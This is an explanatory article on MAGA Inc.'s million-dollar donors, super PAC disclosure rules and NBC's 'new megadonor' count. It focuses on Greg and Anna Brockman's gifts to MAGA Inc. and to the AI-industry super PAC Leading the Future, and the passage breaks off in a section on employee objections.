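# AI and technology executives among the new million-dollar donors to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc.

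## What MAGA Inc. is and how its donors become public

MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump. In January 2026, NBC News reported in *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* that more than a dozen people who each gave it at least $1 million after Trump won the 2024 election had never before given any federal recipient even a tenth as much. They include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp and the investor William Ford, who sits on the board of TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. Two women with relatives who faced prison are also among them.

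A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. MAGA Inc. (committee number C00892471) reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the donor lists of political committees. MAGA Inc. was formed two days after the 2024 election, according to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen, so none of the money in its account helped Trump win that year. An earlier committee with the same short name had supported his campaign.

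### Why the gifts can be unlimited

Before 2010, federal law let a person give a political committee no more than $5,000 a year, even if the committee only bought its own advertisements and gave nothing to candidates. Two court decisions in 2010 removed the limit for such committees. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that the fear of corruption cannot justify a cap on independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with a campaign. On March 26, a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to contributions in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow was a nonprofit founded to pool individuals' money for independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if such spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that does no other kind of spending cannot corrupt either, so the government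 has no ground for capping them.

A district judge had refused to suspend the limit in 2008, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The judge pointed to groups in the 2004 elections that were independent in name but had close ties to the parties, and thought such groups were well placed to sell access to politicians. The appeals court's view prevailed, but critics of MAGA Inc. are in effect still making the district judge's argument.

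SpeechNow also challenged the requirements to register as a political committee and report its donors, but the appeals court upheld both because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about candidates. The records NBC searched exist because of these requirements.

A later case, *Carey v. FEC*, explains an odd word in MAGA Inc.'s paperwork. The case concerned a committee that wanted both to give limited sums to candidates and to take unlimited sums for independent expenditures. In later guidance, the FEC (2011) agreed to allow this if the committee kept the money in separate bank accounts. Such a committee is called a hybrid PAC. Its unlimited account, the "non-contribution account", may pay for independent expenditures, other advertisements that refer to a federal candidate, and general voter drives. The FEC's form had no line for this money, so the agency told committees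 to enter it on Line 17, "Other Federal Receipts", and label it.

MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) for the first half of that year puts all $176,908,595 of its income on Line 17 and nothing on the lines for ordinary contributions. It also lists no gifts to candidates or other committees, so in practice the money was super PAC money. The label "NON-CONTRIBUTION" next to a million-dollar gift identifies the account that received the money, though a first-time reader may think it means the donor gave nothing.

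### What a donor record contains

Ford's entry in that filing is typical. It lists the donor (William E. Ford III), employer (General Atlantic), occupation (chairman and CEO), date (January 16, 2025) and amount ($1,250,000). It also includes a mailing address, a transaction number, the label "NON-CONTRIBUTION" and a running total for the year, which matches the amount because this was Ford's first gift of 2025.

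The form has no space for the donor's reasons, for business the donor has before the government, or for whether anyone asked for the gift. Ford's entry, for example, does not mention ByteDance; NBC found Ford's seat on the company's board listed on General Atlantic's website. Connecting a gift to a government decision therefore requires other sources.

Gifts made through companies are harder to follow in the filings. On February 24, 2025, Extremity Care LLC, a medical supply company in Pennsylvania, gave $5 million. The filing attributes $2.5 million each to two holding companies, and attributes the half from one of them, Buco One LLC, to Oliver Burckhardt, a co-owner of Extremity Care. Only the first entry counts toward the committee's total, so adding up every line would count the same money two or three times. The attributions are still needed to identify the people behind the company.

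### When the public sees a gift

How soon a gift becomes public depends on whether the year has regular federal elections. In a year without them, a committee that does not file monthly submits two reports, one by July 31 covering January through June and one by the following January 31 covering the rest of the year. MAGA Inc. filed its mid-2025 report at 9:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline. Ford's gift, made four days before the inauguration, therefore stayed out of public view for more than six months.

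On that timetable, donations from the second half of 2025 would not have become public until January 31, 2026, but a special election in Tennessee made donations from most of that period public earlier. The election, held on December 2, 2025, filled the 7th congressional district seat that Representative Mark Green had vacated. MAGA Inc. spent about $1.7 million supporting the Republican, Matt Van Epps. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS News' *Live Results*, described this as the super PAC's first spending on a campaign since the 2024 presidential race.

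Under the FEC's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025), a committee that spent money on the race and did not file monthly had to submit an extra report by January 1, 2026. The report had to cover all the committee's donors, whatever their money paid for, from the end of its last report through December 22. MAGA Inc. therefore had to report everything since July 1. It disclosed about $102 million in gifts, including $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It had spent less than 2 percent of that sum on the House race. NBC's analysis drew on this early report. Other super PACs had until the end of January to file, which is one reason NBC could not tell what else the same people had given in 2025.

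MAGA Inc. began disclosing its donors faster in 2026, when it switched to monthly reports, due by the 20th of the following month. A gift made on January 1, 2026 had to be disclosed within about seven weeks, compared with up to seven months for one made a year earlier. The FEC's *2026 Monthly reports* calendar replaces the usual filings around the November election with one due on October 22, covering activity through October 14, and one due on December 3, covering activity through November 23. The next report, due on January 31, 2027, will cover the rest of 2026. Committees must also report some independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but those notices cover spending and don't make donors public any sooner.

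### Who may not give

The court rulings lifted the limits on how much donors may give but left in place several bans on who may give. Foreign nationals, national banks and federal government contractors may not give to a super PAC or to a hybrid PAC's unlimited account.

The contractor ban matters most for the donors on NBC's list. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, it covers companies that hold or are bidding for a federal contract. The ban begins when the agency requests proposals or negotiations start, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or negotiations end, whichever is later. A company with steady federal work may therefore always be covered. The ban extends to personal funds only for people who contract with the government directly or are sole proprietors of businesses that do.

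The ban on contributions from federal contractors does not cover the people who run or own an incorporated contractor. Its stockholders, officers and employees may give any amount from their personal assets. Palantir, which sells software to federal agencies, may not give to MAGA Inc. while it holds those contracts, but Karp, its chief executive, may give his own money and has done so. The law treats the company's money and the chief executive's money as separate even when the same contracts enrich both, so a large personal gift from a contractor's chief executive does not by itself show that anyone broke the rule.

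### How much MAGA Inc. raised

MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and the end of 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for limits on political spending, found that 96 percent of the money came from donors who gave $1 million or more, and 62 percent from those who gave at least $5 million. The largest donor was Foris Dax, the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which gave $30 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million, the same amount as the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, gave together.

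Other counts are higher than $305 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump amasses $483 million war chest to bolster midterm chances* gives $313 million for the period since the election. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January shows that the committee had $304.4 million on the first day of the year. It had already spent $4.6 million in the first half of 2025, so it had received at least $309 million. Interest may explain part of this small gap, since JPMorgan Chase paid the committee $576,721 in interest in January 2026.

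The sum is unusual because of its timing. Joe Biden is the only other president to have attracted much super PAC money in the year after his election. Groups backing him had raised $57 million at the same stage, when most people in politics expected him to run again. The Constitution bars Trump from doing so. It also barred Barack Obama after the 2012 election, and super PACs supporting him raised less than $500,000 by the following June, according to the Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025). MAGA Inc. had raised $198.9 million by the equivalent date. In Trump's first term, the figure was $2.5 million.

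The comparison with Biden covers only super PACs. Biden's allies also used a nonprofit, Building Back Together, which raised almost $41 million in 2021 and did not have to name its donors. Adding that to the $57 million still leaves Biden's side with about a third of what MAGA Inc. raised. NBC cites the nonprofit as a reminder that presidents had rich backers with government business long before 2025.

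Trump will not be on a ballot again, but MAGA Inc. says the money is for the 2026 congressional elections. *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*, by CNN's Schouten, quotes a spokesperson's statement that the money would help candidates who support Trump's agenda. The White House referred questions about the donations to MAGA Inc. The midterms are a real reason to give, because a president's party usually loses House seats in them and Trump had said publicly that losing Congress was the only thing he worried about. The Brennan Center considers this explanation incomplete, because other Republican groups already raise money on this scale for congressional races and MAGA Inc. had published no spending plan by February 2026. It sees the total as a sign of transactional government. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and a single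 donor could have had both motives.

### Donor dinners

Some of the money came in through dinners with the president. Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* reports that Trump hosted and attended at least five between the inauguration and early May 2025. Four were "candlelight dinners" at $1 million a plate, held at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, on March 1, March 15 and April 4, and at his golf club in Virginia on April 24. The fifth was a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million a plate, held at the Virginia club on May 5. The Philadelphia Inquirer later described similar "MAGA Inc. dinners" at Trump's resorts in Florida and New Jersey.

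These prices come from invitations and news releases, and may not be what every guest paid. Public Citizen asked the White House to publish the guest lists. FEC records show who gave and when, but not who attended the dinners. Ford's gift, for example, came before any of the five dinners.

A president can dine with the donors of a committee that must stay independent of candidates because the FEC defines an independent expenditure by how the committee produces its communications. The committee must not make them in consultation or cooperation with a candidate, or at a candidate's request or suggestion. Under that definition, a dinner with donors does not make the committee's later advertisements coordinated. But the dinner can let the president learn who the donors are long before voters can. A guest who paid for a seat on March 1, 2025 did not have to appear in a public filing until July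 31.

### Securing American Greatness

Some of MAGA Inc.'s money comes from donors whose names are not public. Securing American Greatness is a dark money group, a politically active nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Taylor Budowich, the Trump aide who had also founded the earlier MAGA Inc., ran the nonprofit in 2024. According to Sludge's *Trump Got Last-Minute ‘Dark Money’ Injection* (2024), it supplied the vast majority of what that committee raised in the final stretch of the campaign. A week after the election, Trump named Budowich a deputy White House chief of staff.

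The nonprofit reportedly began 2025 with almost $84 million. It spent a reported $17 million on advertisements pressing members of Congress to vote for Trump's budget, and more than $4 million backing a proposed Utah ballot measure to repeal the state's anti-gerrymandering law. It also gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million that year. Anonymous sources said the two groups had raised a combined $400 million by the summer of 2025, but outsiders cannot verify that figure.

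When the nonprofit Securing American Greatness gives to MAGA Inc., the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, the date and the amount. The nonprofit's own donors remain secret, so the public record doesn't show who originally gave about 7 percent of the $305 million. A person who wanted to help Trump's allies without appearing in an FEC filing could have given to Securing American Greatness instead of MAGA Inc.

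## What NBC News counted, and what the count leaves out

NBC News worked with the donors whom MAGA Inc.'s filings do name, and looked for people whose gifts to the committee dwarfed anything they had given before. Its test comes down to three steps:

1. Find the people who gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million after the November 2024 election.
2. Look up each person's earlier federal giving, and find the most that person had given to any one recipient, whether a candidate, a party or another super PAC.
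3. Keep the people whose earlier maximum was less than a tenth of the new gift.

NBC's headline refers to the remaining donors as "new megadonors." The starting date excludes no early gifts, because MAGA Inc. did not exist before the election. NBC counts gifts to the similarly named super PAC that backed Trump's 2024 campaign as earlier giving.

### Three donors put through the test

Greg Brockman easily qualifies for NBC's list. He gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million in September 2025, so an earlier gift of $1.25 million would have kept him off it. His largest earlier gifts were about $2,700 each, Lubin reports in *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member* (2026), The Independent's summary of NBC's analysis. They went to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 and to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman, in 2018. The new gift was more than 4,600 times as large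 as either.

Alex Karp narrowly qualifies for NBC's list. He gave $1 million in December 2024, and NBC found that his largest earlier gift was $90,000, or 9 percent of that amount. He would have been left off if the earlier gift had been $10,000 larger or if the cutoff had been 5 percent. Brockman would qualify under any reasonable cutoff.

Timothy Mellon, a billionaire and longtime Republican backer, does not count as a new donor. On April 29, 2025, he gave MAGA Inc. 70,000 shares in the railroad company CSX, which sold for $1,945,519. That is above the $1 million threshold, but to count as new, he could have given anyone no more than about $195,000 before. Paoli (2025), writing in Fortune, puts his giving to Trump's 2024 super PAC at $125 million.

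The test therefore identifies people whose giving changed, regardless of their business with the government. Jeff Yass, an investor whose company has a stake in TikTok, gave MAGA Inc. $1 million on January 17, 2025, the day after William Ford's gift, and another $15 million on March 6. His interest in TikTok's future was similar to Ford's and he gave nearly 13 times as much, but NBC left him off its list because he was already a megadonor.

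Counting gifts to each recipient separately also makes some experienced donors seem new. Because the law caps gifts to candidates, a person could give the maximum to dozens of them for years, spend far more than $100,000 in total, and still count as new.

### The donors on the list

NBC counted more than a dozen people, and the table covers nine of them. For some donors, coverage of the analysis doesn't give the size of their largest earlier gift. In those cases, the last column shows the maximum the test allows, which is a tenth of the donor's largest gift to MAGA Inc. The true figure may be much lower.

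| Donor | Gift to MAGA Inc. | Date | Largest earlier federal gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | September 2025 | About $2,700 |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | September 2025 | Under $1.25 million (implied) |
| Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir | $1 million | December 2024 | $90,000 |
| William Ford, chief executive of General Atlantic | $1.25 million | January 16, 2025 | Under $125,000 (implied) |
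| Isabela Herrera, daughter of a banker | $2.5 million, then $1 million | December 2024 and July 2025 | Under $250,000 (implied) |
| Elizabeth Fago, businesswoman | $1 million | April 3, 2025 | Under $100,000 (implied) |
| Jerry Jones, owner of the Dallas Cowboys | $1 million | January 9, 2025 | Under $100,000 (implied) |
| Oliver Burckhardt, co-owner of Extremity Care | $2.5 million, through the company | February 24, 2025 | Under $250,000 (implied) |
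| Scott Madden, co-owner of Extremity Care | $2.5 million, through the company | February 24, 2025 | Under $250,000 (implied) |

"Earlier" has to mean before a donor's first gift to MAGA Inc., because otherwise Herrera's $2.5 million gift in December 2024 would disqualify her $1 million gift in July 2025.

### Common misreadings

Most of these donors had given to other federal recipients, though never on this scale. Lubin writes that many of them had never contributed to MAGA Inc. before, but that is true of everyone who gave to a committee only weeks or months old. Lubin also mentions Brockman's gifts to Clinton and McHenry and calls Fago a prominent Republican donor.

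Karp and Herrera gave in December 2024, and Jones and Ford gave in January 2025, before the inauguration on January 20. These four gifts can't have been thanks for anything the new administration had done, though a donor may give in the hope of a later decision. MAGA Inc. already had $23.8 million in the bank on January 1, 2025. Retellings of NBC's findings can obscure this timing. Lubin describes the group as Trump's donors "during the first year of his second term", and Market Realist, a business news site, places most of the donors' first significant gifts in a single year.

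Lubin's headline calls the group Trump's "biggest donors", but of its members, only the Brockmans fit that description. Crypto.com's parent company gave more than they did, and the Brennan Center's list of leading donors also includes the pipeline company Energy Transfer, its executive chairman Kelcy Warren, and Yass. Karp, Fago and Jones gave the minimum needed to make NBC's list. Lubin also calls Brockman OpenAI's chief executive, but Sam Altman holds that post.

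Many outlets credit the Brockmans' whole $25 million to Greg Brockman, including CNN (in Schouten's report), Fox News and Bloomberg Government (in *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest*, 2026). The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million on the same day. Crediting both gifts to him doubles his share of what MAGA Inc. raised between July 1 and December 22, 2025, from about 12 percent to nearly a quarter. The difference matters in a count of people, where the Brockmans are two donors, though it may matter little to anyone asking what the household wanted.

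Singh (2026), in the Reuters report *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, also combines the couple's gifts, but incorrectly states that nearly half of the $102 million came from Brockman, Crypto.com's parent and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov. Their gifts of $25 million, $20 million and $11 million total $56 million, or about 55 percent, so Bloomberg Government's "more than half" is correct.

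### Gifts through companies and spouses

Searching FEC records for a person's name can miss money that the person gave through a company. MAGA Inc.'s mid-2025 filing lists a $2 million gift from Alpha Foxtrot, LLC, in Irvine, California, on April 14, 2025. Only a separate entry 34 pages later connects the money to Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson, the owner of the burger chain In-N-Out. Analysts can also credit the same money to different donors. NBC counted Extremity Care's two owners as donors, while the Brennan Center listed their $5 million under the company's name.

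Sometimes a filing attributes a company's donation only to other companies, so reporters have no individual whose earlier giving they could check. United Wholesale Mortgage, LLC gave $2 million on February 27, 2025. The filing attributes the money to UWM Holdings, LLC, and then divides it between two corporations, SFS Holding Corp and UWM Holdings Corporation.

NBC's count leaves out companies, whose political giving can also increase sharply. United Healthcare Services gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on January 14, 2025. The Brennan Center found that the company's largest earlier political donation was $200,000, to another super PAC in 2022. That donation was 4 percent of the new one, so the company would be on NBC's list if the test covered companies.

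Married couples can divide a gift after making it. Jeffrey Sprecher, chief executive of the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, gave $5 million on June 25, 2025. The filing then moves $2.5 million from his total to that of his wife, Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration. Both halves exceed $1 million, but if a couple split $1.5 million evenly, neither spouse would be counted. And because the test applies to individuals, a person whose spouse had given heavily for years could still qualify as new.

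### Matching names

The second step depends on finding all of a person's earlier gifts, which is difficult with the FEC's data. Jerry Jones appears in the filing as Jerral W. Jones, self-employed, with an address on Cowboys Parkway in Irving, Texas. If a reporter missed gifts under another version of a donor's name, the donor would look newer than he was. Including a namesake's gifts by mistake could remove a real newcomer from the list.

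MAGA Inc. can be confused with Make America Great Again, Inc., the super PAC that had supported Trump's campaign. MAGA Inc. received $10.6 million from that committee on April 30, 2025. The two share a treasurer's address in Massachusetts but have different FEC numbers. Anyone who mixed up their records would count campaign gifts as money given after the election.

Gifts of shares or cryptocurrency can also be misattributed, because the filing lists the firm that converted them into dollars as well as the donor. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks the industry's political spending, lists a $1.5 million gift to MAGA Inc. on April 25, 2025, under the exchange Gemini. According to the filing, the money came from Chase Zimmerman, chief executive of a company called Miles Per Hour, after Gemini sold his digital coins. The site's $4.4 million total for Gemini also includes about $401,000 from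 Eric Schiermeyer, the founder of Gala Games. The two men's gifts make up 43 percent of that total.

### Money outside the data

The count misses anyone who gave through Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit whose $13.75 million contribution on June 30, 2025, could include money from several million-dollar donors. The count may also include people who are not new to large political giving. Someone who had already given millions to political nonprofits would look like a newcomer when making a first large public gift, because FEC records would not show the earlier donations. Past donors to candidates for state office would also look new, since the test covers only federal recipients.

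NBC also had no MAGA Inc. filing for the last nine days of 2025. *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS after the full-year figures came out, puts the committee's 2025 income at more than $289 million. The filings available to NBC covered about $279 million of that, so NBC could not have examined the remaining sum of roughly $10 million.

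The larger gap was in donations to other super PACs, most of which had not yet reported their late-2025 donors. NOTUS, which could use those reports, found that the Brockmans had given another $25 million to Leading the Future, a new super PAC funded by people in the AI industry. MAGA Inc. received half of the $50 million the couple gave that fall. The second gift makes the Brockmans look less like people who suddenly decided to back Trump and more like people who started spending heavily on politics in general, including through a group focused on their own industry.

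### A second count

NOTUS, much like NBC, looked for donors with "little or no history" of federal contributions who were now giving MAGA Inc. millions. It set no numerical cutoff and included companies as well as people. Both analyses feature the Brockmans, but only NOTUS names the venture capitalist Asha Jadeja, the nursing home operator Ben Landa and Crypto.com.

NBC's list omits the largest donor, Crypto.com. Although its parent company had never given to a federal candidate or committee before, NBC counted only people.

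Jadeja's case is less clear. She gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in the fall of 2025. Her earlier donations included $33,400 to a Clinton fundraising committee in 2016 and $100,000 to MAGA Inc. in January 2025. Both are far below a tenth of $5 million, so she seems to qualify. She would be excluded only if NBC used a flat cutoff of a tenth of $1 million and counted her January gift, which was exactly that amount. Sokolov would qualify either way, having made only a few four-figure gifts before giving $11 million in 2025. NOTUS gives no figure for earlier donations by Landa, who gave $5 million in August 2025, so its article does not establish whether he would qualify.

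Neither count measures how much of MAGA Inc.'s money came from newcomers. Fox News reports that the committee received 25 donations of at least $1 million in the second half of 2025, and many large gifts came from people with long records of political giving. Elon Musk gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in June 2025, after spending more than $290 million on the 2024 elections. NOTUS found that Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025 and that Yass gave almost $54.5 million, each more than the Brockmans' combined $50 million. NOTUS also reports that recent gifts have more than made up for the money Republicans lost when older megadonors such as Sheldon Adelson and David Koch died and Robert Mercer nearly stopped giving.

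## Greg and Anna Brockman of OpenAI: $25 million

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc. more than anyone else on NBC's list. Brockman co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. Before that, he was the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. MAGA Inc. received two gifts of $12.5 million each from the couple on September 12, 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, a repost of an SFGATE article on the super PAC's filing. Together, the gifts were the largest contribution in MAGA Inc.'s report for July 1 to December 22.

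The better supported figure for Greg Brockman's largest earlier gift is $2,700, which both NBC News and NOTUS report. NOTUS dates that gift, to Hillary Clinton's campaign, to September 2016. Other accounts say he gave Clinton $5,400. The law at the time capped gifts to a candidate at $2,700 per election and treated the primary and the general election as separate, so a donor could give one candidate $5,400 in two payments. NBC mentions "a handful" of $2,700 gifts, which could include a second one to Clinton. The $5,400 could also be the sum of his $2,700 gift to Clinton and his $2,700 gift to Patrick McHenry in 2018. Both figures are well below NBC's cutoff.

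Brockman had given Clinton and McHenry the most that the law allowed for one election. His 2025 gift is so much larger partly because the law limits gifts to candidates but not to super PACs. Still, he could have written a large check to a super PAC in any year since 2010, and neither news organization found one before September 2025.

### The matching gift to Leading the Future

The FEC report for 2025 from Leading the Future, which supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, shows that the Brockmans gave it $25 million on the same day, in two equal gifts. This brought their political donations that day to $50 million. OpenAI itself spent $5.01 million on federal lobbying from 2023 through 2025, according to *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch.

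The super PAC Leading the Future formed on August 15, 2025. Its first donor was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $25 million on August 22. The filing attributes that money equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave the same amount three weeks later. The only other donor that year was the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000, so the couple supplied almost exactly half of the super PAC's contributions in 2025.

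In February 2026, Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered the new year with $70 million. The super PAC's own FEC report shows $50.3 million raised and $39.3 million left. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the larger ones include affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The nonprofits do not have to name their donors. One of them is Build American AI, which Axios has called a dark money "offshoot", according to the encyclopedia entry *Leading the Future*.

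The Brennan Center names two venture capitalists as supporters of Leading the Future: Ron Conway, who supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and Joe Lonsdale, who gave $1 million to a super PAC backing Trump that year. Neither appears among Leading the Future's donors for 2025. They may have given to another part of the network, or promised money that had not yet arrived. The Brockmans' share of the whole network's money is therefore unknown, and could be well below their half of the super PAC's money.

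At its launch, the group planned to spend on campaign donations and digital advertising for politicians of both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. Its position on regulation would match that of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favored leaving the industry largely unregulated. Yildirim (2026) writes in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the group has also campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI or limits on the industry's data centers, including moratoriums on building them.

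Leading the Future passes its money to other committees, which buy the advertisements. It gave $5 million each to two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, on December 15, 2025, and the same amounts again on February 24, 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows no independent expenditures by Leading the Future as of early June 2026. American Mission supported Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas. Think Big opposed Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in the state. A voter who looked up the funding for a Think Big advertisement would find Leading the Future, and would then have to look up that group's donors to find the Brockmans.

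Some of Brockman's colleagues gave to the other side. Transformer counts 18 contributions from OpenAI employees to Bores, totaling $50,000, and 19 to Scott Wiener, totaling $53,050. Wiener, a California state senator also running for Congress, wrote the state's law on advanced AI safety. The most any of these employees gave a candidate was $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and a general election combined. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was about 120 times as large as all 37 contributions together.

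### What the government did before and after September 12

OpenAI has a lot at stake in Washington. It wants to build data centers quickly, which takes land, permits and electricity, and it lobbies on AI legislation, copyright, privacy and cybersecurity. The issue closest to the Brockmans' gifts is federal preemption, which would override or block state AI laws. Companies that sell the same model in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many of the strictest proposals have come from the states.

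| Date | Event | Distance from the gift |
|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2025 | Trump announces the Stargate data center project with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank | Almost eight months before |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill | Ten weeks before |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Seven weeks before |
| August 26, 2025 | Press reports name Brockman as a backer of Leading the Future | 17 days before |
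| September 4, 2025 | Trump hosts technology executives for dinner at the White House | Eight days before |
| September 12, 2025 | The Brockmans give $25 million to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future | |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | 90 days after |
| January 1, 2026 | MAGA Inc. discloses the Brockmans' gifts | 111 days after |

Most of the policies that helped OpenAI came before the gift. On his first full day in office, Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. Brockman attended the White House event. The administration lent the project its prestige at a time when FEC records showed no donations from Brockman to Trump's allies.

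In March 2025, in its comments on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the administration for relief from state laws that it considered burdensome. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the AI Action Plan, released three weeks later, the administration told federal agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, though it accepted that states may pass prudent ones. Trump called for a single federal standard in a speech the same day. The administration had therefore taken OpenAI's side on federal preemption of state AI laws seven weeks before Brockman gave any money.

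At the dinner on September 4, Brockman thanked Trump and said "this administration has really embraced AI," according to Revolving Door Project. The $50 million followed eight days later, half to Leading the Future and half to MAGA Inc. Fortune had already named Brockman as a backer of Leading the Future in August, so at least that half was under way before the dinner. The published record does not show when the couple decided to give to MAGA Inc. or who, if anyone, asked them to.

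On December 11, after the gift, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it regarded as onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress and how much the states fear losing the money.

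Trump signed the order after Congress had rejected preemption a second time, when Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The order went further than anything the administration had done by September 12, but continued in the same direction. MAGA Inc. disclosed the Brockmans' gifts three weeks after the signing, so voters could not have known about them at the time. The dates are equally consistent with Trump following a settled policy and with a large gift encouraging him to press on. The evidence on that question comes later, with the evidence on the other donors.

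Other administration actions have worked against OpenAI's interests. Briefly notes that Trump's attempts to reduce green energy production could slow construction of the data centers OpenAI depends on. Revolving Door Project writes that Brockman has also pushed for government-backed loan guarantees to lower the cost of building AI infrastructure, but it does not report that OpenAI received any.

OpenAI has also looked to the states for uniform rules. Its chief global affairs officer has described a plan to persuade several large states to pass matching laws, which would in practice create a national standard. Revolving Door Project calls this an attempt to co-opt state policy. The plan suggests that OpenAI wants a single set of rules it can accept more than it wants to avoid state laws, and that the December order is only one way to get those rules.

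### How Brockman explains the gifts

Brockman gave his main public explanation for the donations in a post on X on December 31, 2025, the day before MAGA Inc.'s filing made the sums public. He wrote that he and Anna had begun "getting involved politically" that year, including through contributions, to support American innovation and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector." He argued that the United States had to work closely with the people building AI for the technology to develop responsibly and the country to stay competitive. He praised the president and the administration for engaging directly with the AI community and for their "growth-focused mindset."

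Greg Brockman has given no sign that the donations bought anything. His views were not new, as NOTUS reports that he had argued for minimal regulation before. Citing The Information, NOTUS also reports that his political giving surprised some people close to him because he had taken so little part in politics. Anna Brockman's reasons are harder to establish. The post presents their views jointly, and in place of her employer and occupation, Leading the Future's filing has only a note that the committee had requested this information.

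Brockman defended the donations in an interview WIRED published in February 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* recounts that he presented himself as an apolitical founder who wants AI to benefit humanity. Gizmodo thought he wanted government support for AI at a time when the technology was getting bad press. He would not comment on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out Trump's deportation campaign and whose conduct in American cities had become a major reason for opposition to the president. Gizmodo scorned the idea that a person could finance Trump's movement and still be only a defender of AI.

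Brockman's account explains the gift to Leading the Future better than the one to MAGA Inc. Leading the Future works on AI policy and supports candidates in both parties, so a donor who cared only about AI could reasonably choose it. MAGA Inc. backs Trump's whole agenda, so someone who gives to it for the sake of AI also helps pay for the rest, which is what Gizmodo objects to. Brockman could answer that the president sets AI policy and that supporting him is the most direct way to support that policy. But that answer would make the president's goodwill toward the industry the reason for the gift, which is close to what critics allege. Revolving Door Project accuses Brockman of working with Andreessen and Horowitz to "purchase influence over tech policy."

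### OpenAI's policy on political giving

On June 1, 2026, after months of questions about its president's political donations, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. In it, the company states that it has never given to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it has no employee-funded PAC. It promises to be open about any change. Employees may donate to political groups or advise them, but they speak for themselves when they do.

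The statement names Leading the Future and says the Brockmans dealt with the group in a personal capacity. It says that OpenAI does not direct the group and cannot see into its operations, and that no outside political group represents the company's views. OpenAI also supports "thoughtful regulation," rigorous testing of powerful systems and strong safety standards, and criticizes advocacy groups that hide whom they represent.

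The statement does not name MAGA Inc., although the Brockmans had given it the same amount. Its general sentence about super PACs does cover company money to MAGA Inc. The omission may be only because staff and reporters were asking about Leading the Future, which is active in OpenAI's own field and whose positions outsiders could easily mistake for the company's.

FEC records support OpenAI's position on whose money it was. They list the Brockmans as individuals and show no OpenAI contribution to either committee in the entries for 2025. In other respects, the donations are less clearly separate from the company. Leading the Future's filing lists Brockman's employer and position as OpenAI, as the law requires. OpenAI, which he helps run, would gain from lighter regulation. When NOTUS asked about the personal donations, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to Brockman's post on X.

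### Objections from employees and customers

Some OpenAI employees criticized the donation to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman himself told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways the group had spent its money.

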